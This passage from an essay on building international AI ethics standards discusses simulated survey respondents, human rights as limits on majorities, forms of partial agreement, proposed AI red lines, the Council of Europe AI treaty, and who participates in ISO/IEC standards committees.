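The average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. A model that gave the world's average answer for every country would have an error of about 0.40, which is lower than the error of any of these models when the question named no country. Naming the country more than halved the errors, but they still ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five largest errors were for countries in East and Southeast Asia. Zewail and her colleagues had found the largest errors elsewhere, using different models and questions, so a committee couldn't apply one standard correction to all "non-Western" countries.

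Asking a model to predict how a person from a named country would answer a survey question works better than translating the question into the local language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 survey questions in seven languages. The models' English answers differed from people's actual answers by about 0.31 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching to the local language changed this gap by at most 0.034, and slightly widened it for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction about a person from a named country reduced the gap by only 0.02 to 0.08.

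### Why simulated respondents are a poor substitute for missing people

Surveys miss many populations, and reaching them is slow and expensive. One proposed shortcut is silicon sampling. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person, such as a 54-year-old nurse in Hungary, and has it answer the questionnaire as that person. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a simulated sample of the public.

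The simulated people may have little individuality. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the descriptions gave only basic demographic facts, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was about zero (−0.03 for the median question). Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding further personal details did not consistently improve it. The models barely predicted differences between individuals.

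A simulation can get the total for each question right and still get the individual people wrong. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. If half of the simulated people answer yes then no, and the other half no then yes, the simulation gives the correct total of 50% yes on each question, but no simulated person gives the same pair of answers as a real one.

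Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this problem with a ratio. For each real respondent, they find the most similar simulated one and measure how much their answers differ. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which captures the people whom the simulation represents badly, and divide it by the same figure for real respondents compared with one another:

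coverage gap = *d*₉₅(real to simulated) ÷ *d*₉₅(real to real)

A score of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that chose each answer at random, in the right overall proportions, did better, with a score of 1.16. It had the advantage of using the real totals, but it had no information about how one person's answers fit together. Some stronger models and settings came close to its score or beat it. A committee looking for persistent minorities needs accurate combinations of answers as well as accurate totals.

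The errors can also affect groups that are already easy to overlook. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an earlier study in Singapore in which simulated answers were much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Malays are a minority there, so good accuracy for the country as a whole could hide these errors.

Researchers can detect such errors only by comparing them with a real survey, so a committee couldn't tell an accurate simulation of an unsurveyed population from a stereotype. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail advises social scientists not to replace human participants with language models. Wang found that even averaging neighbouring countries' survey results gave better estimates of a country's answers than either model did, though this works only where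 the neighbours are similar and have been surveyed.

Simulations also can't give anyone a say in a standard. A few hundred interviews in a community's own language would cost more, but participants could explain what they mean by "privacy" or object that the committee has asked the wrong question.

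## Human rights and partial agreement as a basis for standards

Even with better samples and fairer voting methods, a school chatbot's answer to the gay pupil would still depend on what other people think. A standards committee could instead treat human rights as limits that no majority may cross, look for rules that people accept for different reasons, or agree only on what to forbid.

### Human rights as limits on majorities

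During the Second World War, West Virginia expelled Jehovah's Witness children from its schools for refusing to salute the flag, which their faith regards as idolatry. The Witnesses were a small, unpopular group and would have lost almost any vote on the matter. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote".

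The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game, because they override ordinary arguments about what most people want. On this view, some interests matter so much to each person that others may not sacrifice them merely because they outnumber that person. A committee should therefore discard any draft rule that violates a right, however popular it is, and consult public opinion only about the rules that remain. An example of this reasoning is the objection that programming a driverless car to spare children denies old people equal protection.

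The approach gives persistent minorities a guaranteed minimum without a veto over everything else. How much it settles depends on which right is at stake. International law allows no exceptions to the bans on torture and slavery, but few AI standards deal with either. Most affect rights that governments may restrict, such as privacy and freedom of expression. A restriction usually must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. If a tutoring program tells parents about a pupil's worries, it restricts the pupil's privacy but may protect the pupil from harm, and children have a right to both. Competent human rights lawyers could disagree about whether the program should tell the parents.

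Human rights law itself sometimes depends on how widely a moral view is held, so turning to it does not fully avoid head counts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict expression to protect public morals. The European Court of Human Rights goes further and considers how many European countries agree on an issue. In *Handyside* (1976), it upheld the United Kingdom's seizure of a book that gave schoolchildren advice on sex, partly because European countries had no uniform view of morals. In *Dudgeon* (1981), it ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men, and noted that most member states no longer treated such acts as crimes. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti objects that relying on consensus weakens the protection of minorities, who go to an international court because they have already lost at home.

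### Whether these rights are Western

The best-known early objection came from the American Anthropological Association. In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the association's executive board asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. The *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so "respect for individual differences entails a respect for cultural differences". It added that science had found no way to rank cultures, and that a declaration built on one culture's beliefs would apply less well to the rest of humanity. The worry was a practical one because European powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia, often in the name of civilisation.

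The statement left room to oppose governments that conquer weaker peoples or deny their citizens a say. The anthropologist Julian Steward replied that anthropologists could either tolerate everything or fight intolerance, but not both. The American Anthropological Association has since changed its position. In its 1999 declaration, it took the Universal Declaration as a baseline, sought to widen it, and accepted a duty to protest when any society denies people "the full realization of their humanity". Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* confirmed and expanded that commitment.

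Supporters of human rights have often answered the charge of Western bias by pointing to agreement across cultures. The title page of the American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945) credits "a Committee representing principal cultures of the world". In *The Statement of Essential Human Rights (1944)*, the historian Hanne Hagtvedt Vik describes the Institute's statement as the most elaborate code of human rights drafted by then. John Humphrey, who wrote the first draft of the Universal Declaration, borrowed from it. But an American institute had chosen the committee, which weakens the claim that its members represented the world's cultures.

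In 1947 UNESCO sent a questionnaire on human rights to thinkers in many countries and received hundreds of pages of replies, some of which The UNESCO Courier has reprinted. Mahatma Gandhi answered that rights come from duties well done. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights as such but had expressed similar ideas through people's duties to one another. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who introduced the collection that UNESCO published in 1949, told a story about a meeting where someone was surprised that people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

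Maritain's point is philosophically important, but the inquiry is poor evidence of worldwide agreement. UNESCO chose whom to ask, and most of the known replies came from Europe and North America. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale describes tracing a striking claim about the inquiry's findings to a single modern history, whose main source was UNESCO's own 1949 book. The inquiry also didn't produce the Declaration. According to a United Nations record of UNESCO's statement to the commission, the Drafting Committee met in June 1947 and its report reached UNESCO in July, so the drafters had a text before UNESCO commented on it. The historian Samuel Moyn says in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Declaration either.

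Historians have a better reply in the record of who wrote and amended the text. Mary Ann Glendon and Susan Waltz, among others, have described the influence of delegates from outside Western Europe and North America:

- Peng Chun Chang of China argued for leaving God and nature out of the first article so that people of any belief could accept it.
- Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings".
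- Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for economic and social rights.
- Muhammad Zafrullah Khan of Pakistan defended the freedom to change one's religion on Islamic grounds, against objections from Saudi Arabia.

These drafters were not representative of humanity. Chang had a doctorate from Columbia University, and Charles Malik of Lebanon, another leading drafter, had one from Harvard. The United Nations had only 58 members when it adopted the Declaration in December 1948. Forty-eight voted in favour, none against, eight abstained and two were absent. Most people under colonial rule had no vote. By 1966, when the General Assembly adopted two binding human rights covenants with no votes against, many former colonies had joined. The historian Steven Jensen has shown that countries such as Jamaica and Ghana then led much of the UN's work on human rights.

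A sceptic could accept all this and reply that human rights are only an old consensus. A committee that adopts a right simply because 48 governments voted for it in 1948 is still relying on measured agreement, from a smaller and less representative group than a good survey would reach today.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the vote as proof. The vote can still count as evidence, and it meets John Stuart Mill's test of experience better than current opinion about chatbots does, because the drafters had just lived through a war in which governments murdered millions of people. A right can also be justified without any vote. Most of the world uses numerals that came from India, and nobody thinks arithmetic is valid only for Indians. The Western origin of some rights is a reason to check them for bias, but the check has to examine what each right protects and whom it leaves out.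 Coeckelbergh notes that the United States and the EU talk about human rights in their competition with China, which is a reason to distrust some of the speakers more than the rights.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Maritain's story suggests that a committee may not need a common philosophy. Two theories explain how agreement can do without one.

John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus to explain how a democracy could be stable when its citizens disagree about religion and the meaning of life. Such a consensus exists when people with different reasonable worldviews all endorse the same political principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own worldview. If one group became strong enough to impose its own rules, it would go on supporting the shared principles because it believes in them. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that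 each side keeps only while breaking it would be against its interests.

In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the deep theory that would justify it. For example, judges may uphold a worker's claim on the ground that an employer shouldn't punish someone for reporting a crime, without discussing whether the ultimate reason is liberty or welfare. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles to help resolve disputes about particular cases, whereas Sunstein recommended settling the particular case when people can't agree on principles.

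Sunstein also recognised incomplete agreements in which people share an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. The agreement among AI ethics guidelines on "fairness" is of this kind. It can't enable people with different philosophies to decide an actual case, which is what Sunstein valued most.

Suppose a committee is considering a rule that a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. The rule could gain enough support in at least four ways.

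| Kind of agreement | What the supporters share | What happens if one side becomes able to win alone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A vote in favour, for any reason | The majority could already win alone |
| Compromise | A bargain in which each side gives something up | The stronger side has reason to reopen the bargain |
| Overlapping consensus | The rule, which each group supports for moral reasons of its own | Support continues |
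| Incompletely theorised agreement | The rule, and perhaps a modest reason for it | Depends on reasons that nobody has stated |

If 70% of members vote for the rule and 30% think it pointless, it has only majority support. The rule is a compromise if chatbot companies accept it only because the committee dropped a limit on hours of use. The companies would probably withdraw their support once they no longer needed the bargain.

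An overlapping consensus on this rule looks possible. A follower of Kant may hold that deceiving people prevents them from making their own choices. A Muslim may recall the hadith in which Muhammad condemns a merchant for hiding damp grain beneath the dry. Someone who accepts Thaddeus Metz's account of Ubuntu may think that people need to know whether they are in a relationship with another person. But a philosopher can invent such reasons without asking anyone, so researchers would have to interview believers to find out whether they hold them. An ordinary poll wouldn't help because supporters would all tick "agree", whatever their reasons.

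Members who never discuss their reasons could still reach an incompletely theorised agreement on the ground that people should know what they are dealing with. They might do so in an afternoon, whereas Rawls expected an overlapping consensus to develop over a long time.

Agreeing on a rule for different reasons causes problems when the rule needs interpreting. For example, a woman with dementia in a care home might talk every evening to a companion chatbot that she takes for her sister. The chatbot told her what it was on the first day, but she has forgotten, and reminding her makes her cry. A member who supported the rule to prevent fraud may think that telling her family is enough. The Kantian may want the reminders to continue, and the follower of Metz may first ask whether she has stopped talking to the other residents. They all voted for the same rule, but their reasons lead them to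 apply it differently. Agreement without shared reasons therefore works best when rules are specific enough to need little interpretation, or when someone has the authority to settle hard cases.

Rawls's theory is also limited here because it concerned the basic institutions of a democratic society, not technical standards, and counted only worldviews that Rawls considered reasonable. A committee that borrowed the idea would have to decide which objectors were unreasonable, and some minorities would have good reason to fear its decision. Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which covers relations between societies, lists far fewer human rights than the Universal Declaration and leaves out the right to vote.

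### Agreeing only on what to forbid

People who disagree about which policy they want may still fear the same harm. In the earlier example of companion chatbots for teenagers, three groups ranked a ban, parental consent and a warning label in ways that left no stable majority. All three groups could still agree to forbid a chatbot from posing as a real teenager to obtain secrets, though that agreement would not settle which of the three policies to adopt.

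Campaigners for AI "red lines" hope that governments can agree in this way. Red lines are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that the campaigners consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, run the campaign.

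Governments haven't reached such an agreement, and less than a month remains, but they do talk about AI more. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches in September's General Assembly debate mentioned it, up from five speeches four years earlier. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed red lines that month. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification.

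The main obstacle is disagreement about whether the world should have such rules at all. The Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The United States and China have made only a narrow deal on AI incidents. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they do, the framework could come long after the campaign's deadline.

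The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", but it offers only examples and endorses no specific line. It reports that participants at its six workshops in five countries kept raising the same six areas of risk, including autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. However, people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour having some, and it is much easier to agree that autonomous weapons are a risk than to agree which weapons to ban.

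The prohibitions that governments have already discussed suggest that narrowness and vagueness can both make a prohibition easier to agree on, and that it helps at least as much if governments would have to give up little to comply.

| Prohibition | How precise it is | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not decide to use nuclear weapons | Fairly precise | The United States and China, in a 2024 statement by their presidents |
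| No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Vague about what counts as "mass" | All 193 members that UNESCO had in 2021, in a non-binding text |
| No emotion recognition in workplaces | Precise, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons | The EU, in a binding law |
| No lethal weapons without meaningful human control | Vague about what control is "meaningful" | No worldwide treaty |

The nuclear statement is narrow, and it required little compromise because neither president wanted to hand the decision to a machine. UNESCO's wording lets a government with cameras on every street support the ban while denying that its own surveillance is "mass". Autonomous weapons show that vague wording isn't enough to secure agreement when the stakes are high. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November Guterres was still urging governments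 to start negotiating a binding agreement on these weapons.

Vague prohibitions also postpone the dispute until someone tries to enforce them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, compares two examples. A ban on "power-seeking" by AI would be hard to test, because a system might acquire more computing power to finish a harmless task. A ban on self-replication is easier to test because copying involves identifiable actions. But the campaign's own example extends this ban to systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation, and that wording is vague too. The post suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

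Governments can agree on a precise prohibition even when it is expensive. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the substances it controls, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspectors can count barrels of nerve agent, but the OECD post concedes that developers of today's language models probably can't prove their systems will stay within a given red line. A treaty on AI behaviour could therefore be precise and still hard to verify.

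Even a successful list of red lines would leave out most of what AI ethics standards deal with, such as how to test a lending program for bias or what a tutoring program should do with a pupil's secrets.

### From UNESCO to the Council of Europe

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation combines all of these approaches. It begins with human rights and dignity, states broad principles that countries can support for different reasons, and adds a few prohibitions. It opposes mass surveillance and social scoring, and states that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. All of UNESCO's member states adopted it, which is impressive, but the United States had left UNESCO by then, and governments could support the text knowing it would not bind them.

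Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the published drafts of the treaty and finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection as they went along. A 2020 feasibility study had already explained why states might prefer a framework convention, which sets out broad principles, to a treaty with detailed duties. Detailed duties might be premature or obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept general ones.

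The chatbot rule shows how that willingness weakened the text. The first draft, from June 2022, gave people a right to know that they were interacting with an AI system. The July 2023 draft kept this right, except where the fact was obvious, and added the option of interacting with a human "where appropriate". It dropped other specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), also drops the right to know and requires each country only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are told.

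The negotiators similarly removed direct rules for private companies. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but lets each country choose how to address the risks from other companies. The EU has promised to apply the treaty's principles to these companies through its AI Act, while Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

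The treaty doesn't ban any use of AI either. The OECD post describes it as including a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights, but Article 16 only requires each country to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that the country itself considers incompatible. A government that believes its own surveillance respects human rights would not have to consider banning it.

Stoyanova argues that abstract wording doesn't necessarily make the treaty's duties weak, because the treaty requires countries to act consistently with existing human rights law, and judges can use its principles to develop that law. This seems right for countries already subject to a strong court, such as the European Court of Human Rights. Elsewhere, the strength of the duties depends on which human rights obligations a country has accepted and whether anyone can enforce them.

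The public record also does not show whether the final text reflects a shared moral view, a bargain or the negotiators' exhaustion. Critics blamed the United States for diluting the safeguards, but the Council of Europe keeps each country's negotiating position confidential.

The treaty has 21 signatories but hasn't entered into force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By September 2026, the Dutch government treaty database (*Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*) had recorded only one ratification, from the EU, which isn't a member of the Council.

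### The Seoul Statement and local law

Treaties usually leave technical details to others. In a speech in Seoul (*AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*), Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's deputy secretary general, proposed that the treaty supply the principles and that standards bodies "build the operational detail". The Council has also produced HUDERIA, a method that both companies and governments can use to assess an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

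ISO, IEC and ITU made their own commitment at the same summit. In the Seoul Statement, reproduced in full in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), they recognise the "importance and universality" of human rights. That is a stronger endorsement than one might expect from bodies that seek consensus among countries with very different human rights records. The action they promise is weaker, because they commit only to studying the subject and add that standards should be developed "considering human rights". Under that wording, a committee could consider privacy at length and still approve a standard that violates it.

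About 270 people from 49 countries attended the summit. ISO announced the statement at nine o'clock on the first morning, so their attendance doesn't show that they agreed on the text.

The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) welcomes the statement but objects that some existing AI standards refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. It adds that others cover only a few rights, or replace human rights with words such as "ethics" and "trust".

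Suppose an international standard for hiring software requires companies to test for discrimination on every ground that local law prohibits. In a country that protects gay applicants, a company must check whether its software rejects them unfairly, but in a country without that protection it can skip the test and receive the same certificate.

A committee that needs votes has an obvious reason to defer to local law. A national body is unlikely to support a standard that requires companies to break its country's laws, and companies that operate there can't simply ignore those laws. But in many cases the standard and the law wouldn't conflict. A country that doesn't prohibit discrimination against gay applicants usually doesn't require it either, so a standard could make the test compulsory everywhere without forcing anyone to break the law.

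National law can still conflict with human rights, for example by making a chatbot company hand over the names of users who ask about homosexuality. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights advise companies in this position to look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights as far as they can. A standard could require the company to collect as little identifying data as the law permits and to disclose which protections it can't provide. Users in that country would still be less safe than users elsewhere, but people could now see the difference from the company's certificate.

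## Who takes part in standards bodies and what they can decide

The members of a standards committee have to write the rule whether they start from opinion surveys or from human rights. What they write depends on who can afford to take part and on whether technical experts can settle moral disputes.

Standards bodies publish few details about who proposed or drafted a standard, and nobody keeps a public record of which companies use it. Roberts and Ziosi therefore interviewed 50 insiders for their May 2025 study. They used maximum variation sampling, deliberately picking people in very different positions. Some write standards at bodies such as ISO, some work for rival groups such as business consortia, and some have to apply standards in governments or companies. They didn't want to rely only on people who write standards, because those people have an interest in writing more of them. One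 interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

The interviews centred on harmful bias in language models. Interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, and they praised the standards bodies' reputation and procedures. They also described four difficulties: few companies adopt the standards, some groups barely take part, the committees have little experience with moral questions, and the technology changes faster than the committees can write standards. Interviews can be used to identify kinds of problem but not to measure how common they are, and several of the most striking claims come from a single person. ISO supported the study with a research grant, though Roberts and Ziosi report plenty of criticism of ISO.

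### Seats, hours and abstentions

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, has grown from the 31 participating and 16 observing members ISO listed in December 2020 to 49 and 26 by September 2025. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, more than a third of the national bodies come from developing countries, though these countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people.

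The leadership is less varied. The national bodies of rich countries filled 15 of the 17 posts in a list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and those of China and South Africa filled one each. India had none, while Ireland, with about five million people, led the working group on trustworthiness, which deals with bias. These posts matter because their holders judge whether their groups have reached consensus.

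A seat is also of little use to a member who can't keep up with the work. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society representatives struggle to find five. The interviewees said the time and money required keep out civil society, small and medium-sized companies, and the Global South. Members from the Global North bring much larger delegations and speak more, while Southern members often abstain.

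Members that abstain can let through a draft that a few votes from them would have blocked. Suppose 16 of SC 42's 49 participating members are from the South and all of them abstain. The other 33 vote 27 to 6 in favour, and nobody outside the committee votes, so the draft passes with 82% in favour. If four of the 16 had voted against it, the opposition would have been 10 votes out of 37, or 27%, and the draft would have failed.

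Southern members could therefore block many drafts if they voted together. But a national body with one part-time expert may have nobody to write the technical comments required for a vote against a draft. Some members may abstain because they have no preference and others because they didn't have time to read the draft, and the vote count doesn't show which.

The same problem makes unanimity hard to interpret. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) notes that resolutions passed unanimously unless marked otherwise. Most of the unanimous resolutions concern routine business, so the members may well have agreed, but the minutes would look similar if many members seldom spoke.

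### One company in several delegations

Companies have no vote in ISO or IEC, but their employees can join the national committees that decide how each country votes. Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies place experts in more than one of these committees. A company with offices in 20 countries can have local staff argue for the same position in all 20 committees before the international vote.

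Multinationals can readily join the American committee. Its membership list, in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, includes Microsoft, IBM and Intel, as well as the American arms of Finland's Nokia and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. The list doesn't show that any of these companies sits in several delegations or has changed a country's vote. Company experts also have to persuade the other members of each national committee, some of whom may work for competitors.

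If the interviewees are right, companies probably find it easier to stop a rule than to create one. When all 49 participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft needs 37 votes in favour to pass, so 13 votes against can defeat it. A company that wanted to keep a strict limit out of a standard would need to win over about a quarter of the delegations.

Interviewees described OpenAI and some other leading AI developers as largely absent from standards bodies. AI companies have less need to agree on standards than internet companies did, because networks couldn't connect without shared technical standards, while a chatbot works without an ISO standard on bias.

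Campaigners and international organisations can take part through liaison status, which lets them read documents and comment but not vote. ISO lists 28 such organisations for SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a more limited liaison status, at working-group level.

Governments compete for influence too. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from Australia's United States Studies Centre, reports that China has become the most active participant in ISO and IEC overall. The centre found no sign yet that any country had captured either body. It found that China's rise mostly matches the growth of its economy and innovation, while European countries have more influence than their innovation would suggest. Someone who wanted standards to follow the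 world's moral opinions would instead compare each country's influence with its population, and Europe would probably look even more over-represented.

The same study quotes official strategies in which the United States and Australia each seek standards that reflect their own values. A government with that aim is unlikely to change its position merely because respondents to a global survey favour something else.

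### Whether a technical committee can settle a moral question

Even a representative committee might be the wrong place to decide what is fair. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that a process built around technical objections could work for fairness. One said that standards bodies started out measuring devices and checking their safety, whereas what is fair depends much more on the circumstances. In this interviewee's experience, committees concentrate on agreeing on a proper procedure and leave the ethical question unresolved.

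Other interviewees were more hopeful. They agreed that a committee shouldn't prescribe a moral position but thought it could give useful technical guidance at a higher level of abstraction. For example, the 2021 technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

An advantage of this approach is that engineers who disagree about justice can still agree on how to count errors. If face-recognition software fails to recognise 1% of light-skinned people and 9% of dark-skinned people, a utilitarian and a Confucian can measure the difference in the same way.

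Defining bias as inaccuracy also leaves a lot out. Suppose an employer uses software to predict which applicants will stay for five years. Women at this company tend to leave sooner because managers pass them over for promotion. The software predicts this correctly, so it rejects more women. Its predictions might be equally accurate for both sexes, so an accuracy test could find nothing wrong, but many people would think it unfair to reject women because the company treats women badly. The committee can use its definition to avoid that argument, but the employer still has to decide whether to use the software.

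### The four-fifths rule

A committee could instead write a numerical test of fairness into a standard. The best-known candidate is the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. It compares the share of applicants whom an employer selects from each group:

ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group

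A ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. If an employer selects 50% of men, it would have to select at least 40% of women to stay above the line. Three invented employers show how the rule works:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.72 | Yes |
| B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | No |

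Employer B has the worst ratio, but its result could easily be due to chance, and selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8. Employer C passes, although it would have selected 900 more women at the rate it selected men. Statisticians can calculate how likely each gap is to arise by chance, but choosing 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.95 also requires a moral judgment about how large a gap a society should tolerate.

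One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard that follows this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom because of the country's equality laws. The researchers don't explain which law the interviewee meant, and the claim seems too broad if it covers the calculation itself, since British employers can lawfully compare selection rates. Legal problems would more likely arise when an employer acted on the result. If employer A rejected some men because they were men, to raise its ratio to 0.8, it could be committing direct discrimination, which British law generally forbids. British law also has no fixed 80% threshold, so a certificate saying that employer C had passed wouldn't protect it from a claim by the women it rejected.

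The interviewees disagree less than they first appear to. A committee could require employers to calculate selection rates for each group, publish them, and record what gap they consider acceptable and why. An employer could follow this process rule in both countries. The committee would use its technical expertise to make the figures comparable, while legislators and courts would decide what employers must do about them. If a country's law set no threshold, though, employers could choose their own.

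Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They recommend that standards bodies concentrate on well-established "trailing-edge" problems and on management practices, and leave detailed "leading-edge" testing methods to faster organisations. This is sensible for methods of measuring bias, which researchers can improve until most of them agree, but less helpful for moral disputes, because people may still disagree about fairness long after the technology is ordinary.

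### Faster groups and wider ones

The faster organisations include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes tests of AI models. Government AI safety institutes also write guidance that works much like a standard. They can respond to a new model far sooner than ISO, which takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. ISO and IEC have a faster process for specifications that outside organisations have already written, but interviewees considered even this too slow for AI, and it carries a greater risk that companies will get their own text approved with little scrutiny.

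Engineers have bypassed ISO before. ISO tried to write standards for the internet but had little success, because engineers preferred a newer body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Internet companies needed common rules, but rules that protect job applicants from biased software may cost a company money and bring it little in return. An association of developers therefore has less reason to make such rules strict, and job applicants are unlikely to be members.

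United Nations bodies have the opposite strengths. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, held its four-yearly conference in November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 179 member states reached consensus there on the agency's priorities, including AI. *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* (CircleID) adds that they agreed to advance AI standards, though questions about ITU's role in governing the internet remained open. So governments can still agree on a programme of work in a UN agency. Agreeing on what an ethics standard should require would be harder, and ITU has little experience of it. Its AI standards mostly cover the use of AI in networks and mention fairness only in passing.

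### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN brought governments together to discuss AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said that it gave "every country a seat at the table", as ITU (2026) reported. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. That is more than twice the number of national bodies in SC 42, but the Dialogue is for discussion and has no procedure for writing or approving a standard.

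People and organisations sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments would therefore give a different account of the world's priorities than the companies, researchers and campaigners who wrote in.

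Governments also differed over human rights. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the official statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan mentioned human rights. The scholars conclude that countries disagree on whether a human rights approach is needed, and that access to AI is a more promising basis for agreement.

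Their evidence is suggestive, but counting words in a short speech has the same weakness as counting them in ethics guidelines. Japan, for instance, has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so its silence in Geneva can hardly mean it rejects the idea.

The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue took a more optimistic view. In their summary, which appears in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

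- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks.
- The need to close gaps in computing power, skills and institutions.
- Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children.
- International cooperation, since no government or company can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, but a committee couldn't work out from them what to put in a standard. The chairs also didn't test the convergence with a vote.

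### What Southern groups asked for

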